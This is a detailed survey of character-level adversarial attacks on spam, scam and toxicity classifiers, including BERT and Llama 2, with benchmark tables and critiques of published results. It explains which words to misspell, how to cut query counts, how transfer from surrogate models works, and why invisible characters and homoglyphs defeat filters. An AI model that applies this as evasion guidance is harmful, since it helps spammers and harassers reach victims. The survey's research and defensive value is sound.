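Replace-one measures how far the score falls when an unknown word takes the place of xᵢ. The temporal head score measures how much xᵢ adds to the words before it, and the temporal tail score how much it adds to the words after it. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. With λ = 1, the four-word filter gives these values:

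| Word | Replace-one | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| free | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| prize | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| now | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

All four methods rank the words correctly here, but they can give different rankings when words duplicate each other's evidence. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains "free" or "prize", and a message contains "free" followed later by "prize". Replacing only one of them leaves the message flagged, so replace-one gives both a score of zero. The head score is positive for "free" and the tail score is positive for "prize", so the combined score is positive for both.

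DeepWordBug then sorts the words by score and edits them in that order, making one random substitution, insertion, deletion or swap in each word until it reaches its edit limit. Replace-one scoring takes n + 1 queries for n words, and the combined score takes about 2n. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network computes all the head scores in a single pass, but an attacker who can't read its intermediate outputs has to submit every partial message separately.

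The scores were tested on eight datasets with a limit of 30 edits. Against a network that reads words, the temporal tail score was the most effective, reducing accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 7% for random edits. Against a network that reads characters, replace-one was the most effective, with a 49% reduction, while the head score achieved 11%, the same as random edits. The type of edit mattered much less than the choice of word, since the word-level network treated nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word. Swaps were slightly less effective because each one counts as two edits.

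The algorithm as published makes every edit it is allowed, even after the classifier's label changes. In news items averaging 41 words, this can mean misspelling nearly three-quarters of the words. The algorithm also treats unknown words as neutral evidence, but in the Enron email collection about 70% of unknown tokens occurred in spam. The attack therefore worked better at getting legitimate mail flagged than at getting spam through.

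TextBugger addresses both problems by testing each edit before it keeps it. Its black-box version takes a message, the classifier's scores and a minimum similarity to the original, and proceeds as follows:

1. It submits each sentence separately, discards any that the classifier puts in a different class from the whole message, and starts with the highest-scoring one.
2. It ranks the words in that sentence by how far the score falls when it deletes each one.
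3. For the top word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting an inner letter, swapping two inner letters, substituting a look-alike or neighbouring key, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning.
4. It keeps the change that lowers the score most, then moves to the next word until the verdict changes or the text becomes too different from the original.

The fifth change is not a character edit, and the attack used it less than most of the others. Li and colleagues inserted spaces only into words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. They swapped letters only in words of more than four letters. They measured the similarity between the original and edited messages with a language model that turns sentences into vectors, and gave up on a message if the similarity fell to 0.8 or below.

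On film reviews, TextBugger fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services every time, while DeepWordBug fooled them 68% and 56% of the time, respectively. The TextBugger paper attributes DeepWordBug's need for more edits partly to its random choice of edits. In the same paper, 297 crowd workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the edited ones. They noticed only 30% of the added errors, and inserted spaces were the easiest to spot.

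These checks don't protect the parts of a message a spammer needs to keep intact. When Sabir and colleagues ran TextBugger on Twitter spam, it altered 98% of the web addresses, so they barred their own attack from changing web addresses, email addresses and names in emails. Published success rates for attacks without such a rule probably overstate how often they produce a message a spammer could use.

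### Searching character by character

Both of these attacks choose a word first and then a character. Charmer, the attack in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), searches over individual character positions instead. It puts a placeholder between every two adjacent characters and at the start and end of the text, so "Free" has nine positions (four letters and five placeholders). Replacing a letter with another letter is a substitution, replacing a placeholder with a letter is an insertion, and replacing a letter with a placeholder is a deletion.

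For a text of L characters and an alphabet of a characters, this gives (2L + 1)(a + 1) candidates for each edit, some of them duplicates. A text message of 160 characters and an alphabet of 70 would give 22,791, and checking every combination of two edits would mean more than 500 million. Charmer reduces the work by making one edit at a time and by trying only some of the positions:

1. It puts a space in each position in turn, or deletes the space if there is one already, and records the effect.
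2. It keeps the 20 positions with the largest effect and tries every character, as well as deletion, in each.
3. It makes the best of these edits and starts again from the new text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

Charmer measures an edit's effect by subtracting the score of the correct class from that of the highest-scoring wrong class. For a spam filter, this is the score for "legitimate" minus the score for "spam", and the attack has succeeded once the difference reaches zero. In the example, each edit takes 321 queries to rank the positions and 1,420 to try the characters. Repeating the ranking for each edit adds queries, but it lets Charmer take earlier edits into account, which DeepWordBug and TextBugger do not do when they rank words.

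Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions for Charmer because using more added little in a test on film reviews. Selecting positions this way worked much better than picking them at random. On news items, Charmer fooled BERT in 98.5% of cases with an average edit distance of 3.7, compared with 60.5% and 11.8 for DeepWordBug and 50.9% and 19.8 for TextBugger. A more exhaustive character search by Pruthi and colleagues succeeded in 90.0% of cases but took 49 seconds per text, compared with 9 for Charmer.

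Charmer succeeded more than 95% of the time against both BERT and RoBERTa on all five benchmarks, and it beat the best rival attack by up to 23 points. Against Llama 2, a larger language model, a faster version of Charmer that keeps only one position succeeded in 93.5% to 97.1% of cases on three benchmarks.

None of these benchmarks involves spam or abuse. One contains film reviews, one contains news items and three contain sentence pairs, where the task may be to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. A single word can determine the answer in that task, while an advertisement often repeats its offer in several words and may need more edits. Charmer also has no rule against producing real words, so an edit that changes the meaning could count as a success. The similarity check used a language model, which provides weaker evidence of readability than a test on people.

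The greedy search can also miss two edits that work only together. For example, if a message contains both "free" and "prize" and the filter flags either word, editing only one of them shows no benefit.

### Calculating the edit from the weights

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can estimate the effect of an edit without trying it. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) used gradients, which measure how the classifier's error responds to small changes in its input, to find the 50 most influential characters in each text. They treated words with at least three of these characters as important and joined neighbouring important words into phrases. In one description of a film, changing "film" to "flim" switched the classifier's prediction from "Film" (99.6% confidence) to "Company" (99.0%). They used the gradients only to choose where to edit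 and took the misspelling from a collection of common errors.

HotFlip calculates both. A character-level classifier represents each character as a row of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the character. If J is the classifier's error on the message, replacing character a with b at place j of word i changes it by approximately

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

The first term estimates the effect of switching on the entry for b, and the second estimates the effect of the entry for a, which the flip switches off. The attacker runs the classifier forward once to get the error and backward once to get the gradients, and can then compare all 11,040 possible substitutions in the 160-character message.

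Ebrahimi and colleagues treated insertions and deletions as chains of substitutions. To insert an "x" after the "r" in "free", for example, HotFlip changes the third letter to "x", leaves the fourth as "e" and puts another "e" in the empty fifth place. HotFlip scales down the estimates for longer chains so that they aren't chosen merely because they change more characters. In the experiments, about 80% of the chosen edits were substitutions, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

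To find several edits that work well together, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at each step and recalculates the gradients for each. This produced confident errors more often than keeping only the best solution. With a beam width of b, a search for r edits takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every substitution instead would take on the order of brLa forward passes, or 224,000 for two edits in the example.

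HotFlip's formula is only an approximation, because gradients describe small changes and replacing a character is a large one. It also can't be applied directly to the letters in a word-level filter, which looks up whole words in a table. Gao and colleagues found that choosing the words with the largest gradients did much worse than using their own black-box scores. It lowered the word-level network's accuracy by only 16% on average, or about 21% after correcting an apparent copying error in their table. A large gradient means that the score is sensitive to slight changes in a word's vector, but it doesn't predict the effect of replacing that vector with the one for "unknown". HotFlip's formula compares specific replacements, which may be why it works so much better.

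The next table compares how much work two edits take in a message of 160 characters, 30 words and two sentences, again with an alphabet of 70.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits or keyword list | nothing | no queries |
| DeepWordBug, replace-one | scores | 31 queries |
| TextBugger | scores | up to 43 queries |
| Charmer, one position | scores | 780 queries |
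| Charmer, 20 positions | scores | 3,500 queries |
| HotFlip, beam of ten | weights | up to 20 forward and 20 backward passes |

### Trying the edits on another classifier

A sender without access to a filter can train a similar one, attack that, and send the resulting messages to the real target. This works to the extent that the edits transfer, meaning that they also fool a classifier they were not designed for. The sender can even use HotFlip, which requires the model's weights, because the attack runs on the sender's own model.

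*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) reports that the tokeniser has the most effect on whether an attack made for one model also works on another, followed by the network's architecture, the type of word vectors and the size of the model. This fits how character edits work, since filters with similar word lists fail to recognise the same edited words. Some of the paper's tests used synonym substitution, so the ranking may not fully hold for character edits.

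Transfer was also asymmetric, so edits made against model A may work on model B even if edits made against B don't work on A. Pretrained models resisted transferred attacks better than other models did. Attacking a small group of models together produced edits that transferred much better than those made against a single model. The authors advise including at least one model for each type of tokeniser in the group.

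Gao and colleagues found that edits made against one word-level network reduced the accuracy of similar networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Li and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Edited film reviews that fooled their own models also fooled commercial services and another outside classifier in 14.5% to 39.5% of cases. For toxic comments, the range was 23% to 54%. Perspective made errors on at most 38% of the transferred comments, compared with 60% when TextBugger could query it directly.

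The difference probably has two causes. Gao and colleagues' networks all took whole words as input and had similar designs. DeepWordBug also uses its full budget of 30 edits, while TextBugger stops as soon as the first classifier's label changes, so a slightly stricter second classifier may still flag the message. An attacker who relies on transfer would do better to keep editing beyond that point, though this would make the message somewhat harder to read.

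Results on spam don't fully follow the tokeniser rule. Sabir and colleagues used TextBugger against a word-level network and tested the edited messages on three others. Of the edited Enron emails, 51% fooled a character-level network, but only about 17% fooled each of two word-level ones. On Twitter spam the order was reversed, as 12% fooled the character-level network and 31% and 50% fooled the word-level ones. These messages also contained synonyms and damaged web addresses, so they are an imperfect test of character edits, but the results suggest that one can't predict transfer from the tokeniser alone.

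### What real senders can find out

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer all need numerical scores. Perspective provides them, so someone writing abusive comments can test a wording against it, though the platform where the comment will appear may use a different classifier. An email filter normally shows an outsider only whether a test message reached the inbox, and that may have depended on the sender's reputation rather than the text.

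Scoring words is much harder when the classifier gives only a yes-or-no answer. In the four-word example, no single edit changes the verdict, so "free" looks no more important than "now". A sender who tried pairs at random in the 20-word version would need about 48 test messages on average to find one that passes. A more efficient method starts with every word misspelled, so that the message passes, then restores the words one at a time and undoes any restoration that gets the message flagged. For the four-word message, this takes five tests and always ends with one of the three successful pairs.

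*PivotAttack* (2026) calls access to labels alone the most restrictive and realistic setting, and describes most existing label-only attacks as working from the outside in, much like the restoration method. Researchers are now trying to reduce the number of queries these attacks need. *LBA* (2026) reports better results than earlier label-only attacks at low query budgets, on six language models and four datasets. But according to *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), existing label-only attacks all replace words with synonyms. So there is little direct evidence of how well character edits work under the conditions that most spammers face.

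Attackers are also limited in how many queries they can make. Li and colleagues note that commercial services restrict free use, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) cites the difficulty of making many queries in practice as a reason to rely on transfer instead. A spammer with several accounts could probably send a few dozen test emails. Sending Charmer's 3,500 near-identical messages would be slow and likely to attract attention, unless the spammer ran the search on a private copy of a similar filter.

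Bulk senders can use the result of one search in messages to many recipients, and can reuse a successful spelling in later campaigns until the filter learns it. Someone who harasses one person with a few messages has less reason to run a search and will more likely respell the obvious insult by hand.

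## Measured damage to spam, phishing and scam filters

Gao and colleagues made an early measurement of how much character edits degrade a neural spam filter. They tested the DeepWordBug attack on the Enron collection, which contains about 17,000 spam emails from several sources and about 16,500 legitimate ones from Enron employees' mailboxes. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, quote the result as a fall in accuracy from 99% to 40%, citing the 2018 workshop version of the paper. Another version gives a range of results, depending on how the attack chose what to edit. It covers a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads an email word by word, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of characters.

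| How the attack chose its targets | Accuracy, word-level LSTM | Accuracy, character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| At random | 67.8% | 85.5% |
| Largest gradient | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Temporal head score | 56.3% | 85.1% |
| Combined score | 48.1% | 75.4% |
| Replace-one score | 39.1% | 76.4% |
| Temporal tail score | 25.8% | 78.7% |

The attack could make up to 30 edits per email, which for the word-level network meant misspelling about 16% of the words. The LSTM's resulting accuracy of 25.8% is worse than guessing, and since half the emails are spam, it can have caught at most about half of the spam. But wrongly flagged legitimate mail probably made up the larger part of the damage. Unknown words in this collection came mostly from spam, as noted earlier, so thirty of them may be enough to make an ordinary email look like spam. This would also explain why random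 edits lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 30% of its original value on Enron, but by at most 10.5% on the seven collections unrelated to spam.

### Six email filters

In a broader comparison, Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural filters on each of three collections: Enron, SpamAssassin (about 9,400 emails) and TREC 2007 (about 75,000). Five take whole words as input: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer that gives some words more weight than others, a CNN, a plain feed-forward network, and a transformer, the type of network on which BERT is based. The sixth is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that had already been trained on a large body of general text.

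The attack changed 30% of the letters in each of the words it targeted, which were 3% of the total. At that rate "localhost" becomes "lclhst" after deletions and "loscahblhost" after insertions, both much harder to read than "fr3e". The attack targeted words typical of spam in the spam emails and words typical of ordinary mail in the rest. The table gives the accuracy on Enron, and its last column gives the accuracy when the attack removed the targeted words completely.

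| Filter | No attack | Swap | Deletion | Insertion | Replacement | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 85.11% | 80.32% | 64.43% | 85.34% | 65.35% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 89.80% | 87.89% | 79.88% | 90.14% | 80.49% |
| CNN | 98.90% | 88.39% | 87.29% | 77.11% | 88.39% | 77.58% |
| Feed-forward | 98.40% | 89.84% | 88.49% | 79.36% | 90.02% | 79.58% |
| Transformer | 97.17% | 90.11% | 87.20% | 85.41% | 90.32% | 85.66% |
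| DistilBERT | 97.31% | 72.67% | 78.94% | 63.67% | 76.68% | 81.26% |

A filter that gave every email the same label would be about 52% accurate on this test, so an LSTM with 64% accuracy has lost most of its advantage over such a filter.

The last column shows that, for all five word-level filters, insertion had the same effect as removing the chosen words, to within one percentage point. Insertion therefore seems to have made nearly every chosen word unknown, while the other edits presumably left some words intact or turned them into other known words. Hotoğlu and colleagues instead attribute the greater damage from insertions and deletions to the change in word length, but a network that looks up whole words has no information about their length. Inserting letters harmed DistilBERT far more than removing the words did, evidently because it splits a misspelled word into pieces that misled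 it.

It is unclear which kind of error the filters made. Hotoğlu and colleagues write that the insertions caused filters to pass spam as legitimate, but their table doesn't fit this. For the LSTM under insertion, it lists 852 true positives and 2,395 false positives, which add up to 3,247, the same total as without any attack. That total should be the number of emails the filter flagged, which would hardly stay the same while the attack changed more than 2,000 verdicts, so the column labels must be wrong. If 3,247 is really the number of legitimate emails, which would match the 99.89% recall in the same row, the LSTM wrongly flagged 74% of them and still caught nearly all the spam. Only the accuracy figures are safe to use, and they don't measure how much spam got through.

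The paper also compares three ways of choosing the words. The first is the replace-one score from DeepWordBug. The second uses attention weights, which measure how much each word contributes to the internal summary of the email in the LSTM with attention. The third, which Hotoğlu and colleagues introduced and called spam weights, submits each word to the LSTM as if it were a complete email and records the resulting spam probability.

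Spam weights did by far the most damage. Under insertion, they reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 64.43%, compared with 95.86% for attention weights and 96.13% for replace-one. For the CNN, the figures were 77.11%, 95.12% and 94.65%. Spam weights also took less than a minute to calculate, while replace-one took hours. They probably worked better partly because a word's spam weight doesn't depend on the rest of the email, so unlike the replace-one score, it stays high even when other words provide the same evidence. The LSTM was also at a disadvantage because it had supplied the weights. The results for the other filters show how well the chosen words transfer.

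Replace-one had a weak effect here, although the same method brought Gao and colleagues' LSTM down to 39.1% on the same collection. The number of edited words probably explains most of the difference. DeepWordBug could misspell 30 words in each email, while 3% of an average 190-word Enron email is only about six words. Hotoğlu and colleagues report a similar pattern on SpamAssassin and TREC 2007, with less damage on TREC, where they edited 0.3% of the words.

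### Text messages, phone apps and open models

Salman and colleagues tested filters that people use and reported detection rates, which show directly how much spam gets through. Their collection of 67,010 text messages dates from 2012 to 2024 and combines several public datasets with messages from Twitter and official scam-reporting sites. They set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing, then drew 300 of the spam messages at random for editing. The visible edits follow the rules described earlier and change at most one character in each listed keyword.

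They tested three groups of filters on the edited messages:

- seven open models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. Salman and colleagues had downloaded 33, but only 11 would run, and they attacked the seven whose accuracy exceeded 80%.
- three phone apps, Mezo on Android and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone, all with their default settings.
- seven models that they trained themselves, from simple word counters to a small version of BERT.

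The researchers tested the apps by sending real text messages from a new SIM card and checking by hand which ones each app flagged. The new number had no history, so a filter could not rely on the sender's reputation. The next table shows the detection rates for some of the filters. The SVM (support vector machine) here classifies messages by their word counts, and fastText is a fast linear classifier based on learned vectors.

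| Filter | Unaltered | Space | Insertion | Deletion | Look-alike | Swap | Invisible | Homoglyph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 59.4% | 66.2% | 64.7% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 69.8% | 63.2% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 68.4% | 58.3% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Open RoBERTa | 99.7% | 58.7% | 86.0% | 94.1% | 72.7% | 77.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
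| Open DistilBERT | 97.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 95.4% | 75.3% | 77.8% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| Open tiny BERT | 78.3% | 81.1% | 89.0% | 80.6% | 87.2% | 80.4% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| Own BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| Own fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Own LSTM | 93.9% | 49.7% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 75.5% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
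| Own CNN | 85.5% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 42.6% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Own SVM | 76.8% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Mezo, the best of the apps, missed about one in ten spam messages before the edits and more than half when the keywords contained an added space. The added space was the most damaging visible edit for all three apps, and the two invisible edits, which arrived intact in the delivery test, did even more damage. On the full test set, the apps also wrongly flagged between 4% and 13% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.3% for the researchers' own BERT, so a reluctance to flag messages doesn't explain their low detection rates.

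The paper also lists the apps' detection rates for reordered text, such as 31.7% for Mezo. These rates are hard to interpret because reordering failed the delivery test, so the apps can't have received the intended message.

The number of messages in the test is uncertain. The paper reports percentages such as 99.74% and 96.94% for combinations of these models on the same messages. These are impossible with 300 messages but correspond to 391 and 380 out of 392. The table's figures for the individual open and self-trained models also fit 392, but Mezo's 89.6% fits neither 300 nor 392. With 392 messages, the margin of error for a detection rate near 50% is about five percentage points, so the small differences between insertions, swaps and look-alikes mean little.

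More seriously, the detection rates before editing don't match those on the full test set. The open RoBERTa model caught 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages in the full set, but 99.7% of those in the smaller set before editing. The SVM caught 90.5% in the full set and 76.8% in the smaller one. A random sample of this size should come within about five points of the full set. Comparing a filter's results before and after an edit is therefore safer than comparing one filter with another.

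The edit budget is also not entirely clear. The written rule allows one changed character per keyword, but the accompanying formula allows only one changed word in the whole message. The large drops in detection suggest that the written rule is correct, since a single misspelling would hardly reduce the SVM's detection rate from 76.8% to 12.5%. Salman and colleagues don't report how many keywords they changed in a typical message.

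### When an edit backfires

The open tiny BERT caught more spam after every kind of visible edit. Inserted letters raised its detection rate from 78.3% to 89.0%, so it caught 42 more of the 392 messages. Look-alike characters raised the rate to 87.2%. Salman and colleagues don't give a reason, but two explanations seem plausible.

The first is that the model has learned to treat odd spellings as a sign of spam, as Graham's filter did with "V1agra".

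The second involves the choice of words. Salman and colleagues edited words that are frequent in spam, but some of these may be even more frequent in ordinary messages. Suppose the four-word filter used earlier also gives "please" a weight of −0.8. The message "Please claim prize now" then scores −0.6, a spam probability of 0.35, and passes. If the sender misspells "please" as "plaese", the filter no longer recognizes the one word that made the message look harmless. The score rises to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55, so the filter flags the message.

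A further test in the paper supports this second explanation. When Salman and colleagues replaced keywords with other words that occur in similar contexts, which created no misspellings, the model's detection rate also rose, to 85.2%. Invisible characters, an edit the model had presumably never seen, still reduced its detection rate to 55.6%.

An attacker who could see this model's score would reject an edit that raised it and try another, as TextBugger does. The rise therefore suggests that the researchers did not tailor their edits to this model. They describe searching for edits that cause errors, but don't state which classifier guided the search. A tailored attack on each filter would probably have done more damage than the table shows.

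### Which models withstand edits best

Filters that count words lost the most, as expected from how they look words up. The SVM's detection rate fell below 20% under every edit. The random forest and LightGBM, two classifiers that combine many decision trees, fell from 61.7% and 62.8% to 13% or less. The SVM detected exactly the same share of messages, 13.3%, with invisible characters as with homoglyphs. The random forest, LightGBM, the CNN and fastText also each had identical rates under these two edits. Presumably each filter lost the same words in both cases and had to judge the message by the rest.

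fastText can use parts of words, which should help with misspellings. The paper lists it as doing so, but the settings it gives mention only sequences of up to three words. This may be why fastText did worse than BERT under visible edits.

Filters that split text the same way can still respond differently to edits. Salman and colleagues gave their LSTM and CNN the same list of 14,000 words and a single "unknown" entry for everything else. With homoglyph edits, the LSTM still caught 72.4% of the spam, while the CNN caught 32.1%. The LSTM may have learned to associate unknown words with spam. That could also explain why it wrongly flagged more legitimate messages on the full test set, 2.9% compared with 1.8% for the CNN.

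Preprocessing strongly affects the detection of spam that contains invisible characters. The open DistilBERT caught 91.3% of this spam and the researchers' own BERT caught 94.9%, but the open RoBERTa caught only 17.6%. BERT's standard tokeniser discards most invisible characters before it splits the text, whereas RoBERTa's turns them into extra tokens. Discarding invisible characters doesn't protect against homoglyphs, which reduced the detection rate of the researchers' own BERT to 41.3%, well below that of the simpler LSTM.

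The two large comparisons seem to disagree about pretrained models. BERT was the most robust of Salman and colleagues' own models under visible edits, but DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy in Hotoğlu and colleagues' test under insertions, swaps, replacements and deletions. The edits were quite different, though. Salman and colleagues changed one character per keyword, which often leaves a recognisable piece of the word, whereas an attack that changes 30% of the letters may leave little except short fragments. Hotoğlu and colleagues also removed common words such as "the" and reduced the others to their stems before training. This suits a model that counts words, but DistilBERT was pretrained on complete sentences and probably works better with them.

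There is less evidence on filters that read single characters. On Enron, Gao and colleagues' character-level CNN never fell below 69% accuracy, while their word-level LSTM fell to 25.8%. However, thirty edits affected only about 4% of the characters in an average email in this experiment, compared with 16% of the words. Sabir and colleagues' transfer test on Enron, described earlier, found the opposite: the character-level network made more errors than the word-level ones. Reading characters seems to help against misspellings that turn known words into ones outside a filter's vocabulary, but it doesn't always.

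### Edit budget and training data

Similar models can give very different results when the edits or the training data change. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT on 4,459 text messages from the public SMS Spam Collection. On unaltered test messages, it was 98.75% accurate and caught 93% of the spam. They then changed a few spam messages in fixed steps, first substituting characters, then adding spaces, then appending a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None got past the filter, and the spam probability barely changed in most of the examples shown.

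One of the messages began "WINNER!!" and offered a claim code. The edits turned "network customer" into "netw0rk cust0mer" but left "WINNER!!" and "claim" alone, so they removed minor evidence of spam and kept the strongest. Hummel and colleagues intended this as a mild teaching experiment and did not search for better edits. The test also had too few messages to rule out a substantial effect. If such edits got one spam message in four past the filter, a test with five messages would still show no successes about a quarter of the time. In Salman and colleagues' test, where the edits covered a list of 500 keywords, look-alike characters got more than a fifth of the previously caught spam past the open DistilBERT.

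Training data may matter as much as the type of model. When spaces were added to the spam, four open models built on BERT or DistilBERT caught only 53% to 66% of it, whereas Salman and colleagues' own BERT caught 94.1%. Their model has only four layers, so size can't explain its advantage. They trained it on about 57,000 messages from the same collection as the test messages, which probably includes many misspellings because it contains real spam from as late as 2024. The open models were trained on other data, some of it probably older. A company that trains a filter on its own recent traffic might therefore see less damage than was measured in the open models, at least until senders change their methods.

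Message length also matters, since a long email can repeat its offer many times and may need more edits than a text message. This may be why, according to Hotoğlu and colleagues' summary, Ozkan and others (2019) found that splitting and disguising words in emails had only limited effects on naive Bayes and SVM filters. In the text messages, similar edits cut the SVM's detection rate to less than a quarter of its original value.

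### Phishing and scams

Most of these results concern spam in general. Salman and colleagues count fraudulent text messages as spam and don't report separate detection rates for edited scams. Their BERT caught 910 of 913 recent scam messages from Smishtank, a site where people report phishing texts, but those messages were unaltered, so the result doesn't show whether the model would still catch them after character edits. The closest evidence comes from SpamDam, a 2024 study of SMS spam. According to Salman and colleagues, it found that invisible characters and homoglyphs defeated spam classifiers that had not been trained on such edits.

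Scammers may also have less need for misspellings than advertisers do. Salman and colleagues sorted a sample of unaltered spam that most of the phone apps had missed. Messages about finance, account alerts, deliveries and bank cards made up 33% of these misses, compared with 14.5% of the open models' misses. These are shares of the missed messages, so they don't show how often the filters miss each type. Many of the messages imitated genuine notices, such as a password reset from a bank. Editing their words would therefore remove little evidence that a filter could use, and an obvious misspelling could make the recipient suspicious. Invisible edits wouldn't raise that suspicion, so they probably appeal to scammers more than visible ones do.

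A test with entirely new wording supports the same conclusion. Hotoğlu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to write 500 ordinary emails and 500 spam emails, many of which promised prizes or discounts for a click or personal details. They then ran the emails through the six filters trained on Enron. By the paper's recall figures, the five word-level filters caught only 5.6% to 7.6% of the spam, even though it contained no character edits. DistilBERT caught 98%, but it also seems to have flagged more than half of the ordinary emails.

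## Measured damage to toxicity and harassment detectors

Perspective, a service built by Google and Jigsaw, scores how likely a comment is to be rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its developers trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. On 24 February 2017, just after the service appeared, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from its website and edited the offensive words by hand. They put a dot inside a word ("st.upid"), doubled a letter ("idiiot"), swapped two letters ("stuipd") or put spaces between all the letters. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the edited ones between 2% and 20%.

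A website that hid every comment scoring above 50% would therefore have let all nine through. Hosseini and colleagues tried different edits until the score fell, and they found the service fairly robust to random changes in the offensive words. However, an edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so someone could build a dictionary of successful spellings and reuse them without further testing.

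### What has changed in Perspective

Two later papers repeated some of these edits. The table gives Perspective's scores for phrases that contain the edited words. The 2018 figures come from *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018), and the 2022 figures come from *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023).

| Edit | Original phrase, 2017 | Edited, 2017 | Edited, 2018 | Edited, 2022 |
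|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot → idiiot | 84% | 20% | 94% | 88% |
| moron → mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 64% | 86% |
| stupid → stuipd | 89% | 17% | 82% | not tested |
| stupid → st.upid | 86% | 2% | 38% | not tested |
| Screw → S c r e w | 79% | 17% | 78% | not tested |

By 2018, eight of the nine edited phrases scored above 50%. Doubling or swapping letters barely worked anymore, but the five phrases edited only with dots still scored lower, between 38% and 79%. Ye and colleagues retested one of the dotted phrases, which had reached 86% by 2022.

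These phrases had been public since 2017, so the improvement on them may not extend to new spellings. Edits from later attacks still partly worked in 2022. "Bullshkt", which had lowered one comment's score from 79% to 7% in a 2019 paper, now gave a score of 55%.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective has not improved significantly since 2017. This does not necessarily contradict the retests, because the paper studies negated insults, such as "not an idiot", rather than misspellings. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) also found serious weaknesses after a major update to the model, using a benchmark built around the meaning of comments. Perspective may well have improved at handling misspelled words without improving much at interpreting whole sentences.

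### Typos, spaces and the word "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues tested simple edits on seven hate-speech detectors that they rebuilt from earlier papers. Two read short runs of characters and had learned from comments on Wikipedia. The other five read whole words and had learned from tweets. The edits needed no search and no access to the detector:

- typos, made by swapping two inner letters of a word
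- digits in place of similar-looking letters
- a space at a random point inside each content word
- removal of all the spaces in the message
- 10 to 50 common English words added at the end.

The results are F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number,

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Only hateful messages were edited, so the number of false positives stayed the same and every fall in F1 came from missed hate speech. For example, if a detector starts with 75% precision and catches 75% of hateful messages, a fall in F1 from 0.75 to 0.54 means it now catches only 46% of them, and a fall to zero means it catches none.

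| Detector | Unaltered | Typos | Digits | Added spaces | No spaces | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Words, CNN with recurrent layer, tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Same design, tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
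| Same design, tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Words, LSTM, tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Words, logistic regression, tweets A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Removing the spaces defeated every word-level detector, because the whole message became one unknown word. The character-level detectors lost only the character sequences that include the start or end of a word, and still caught many of the messages. Adding spaces had no effect on the character-level detectors.

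The table probably exaggerates the advantage of reading characters, though. The Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20, so the character-level detectors also had more text to work with. Gröndahl and colleagues trained all the two-class designs on each collection and found that they performed about equally well on unaltered text, but the attack results cover only the original pairings of design and collection. The training data clearly mattered, since the same neural design scored 0.43 with added spaces after training on one set of tweets and 0.08 after training on another.

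One of the word-level networks had also learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, the reverse of the pattern in the Enron emails. Respelling an insult therefore hides the abusive word from this network and also makes the message look more harmless.

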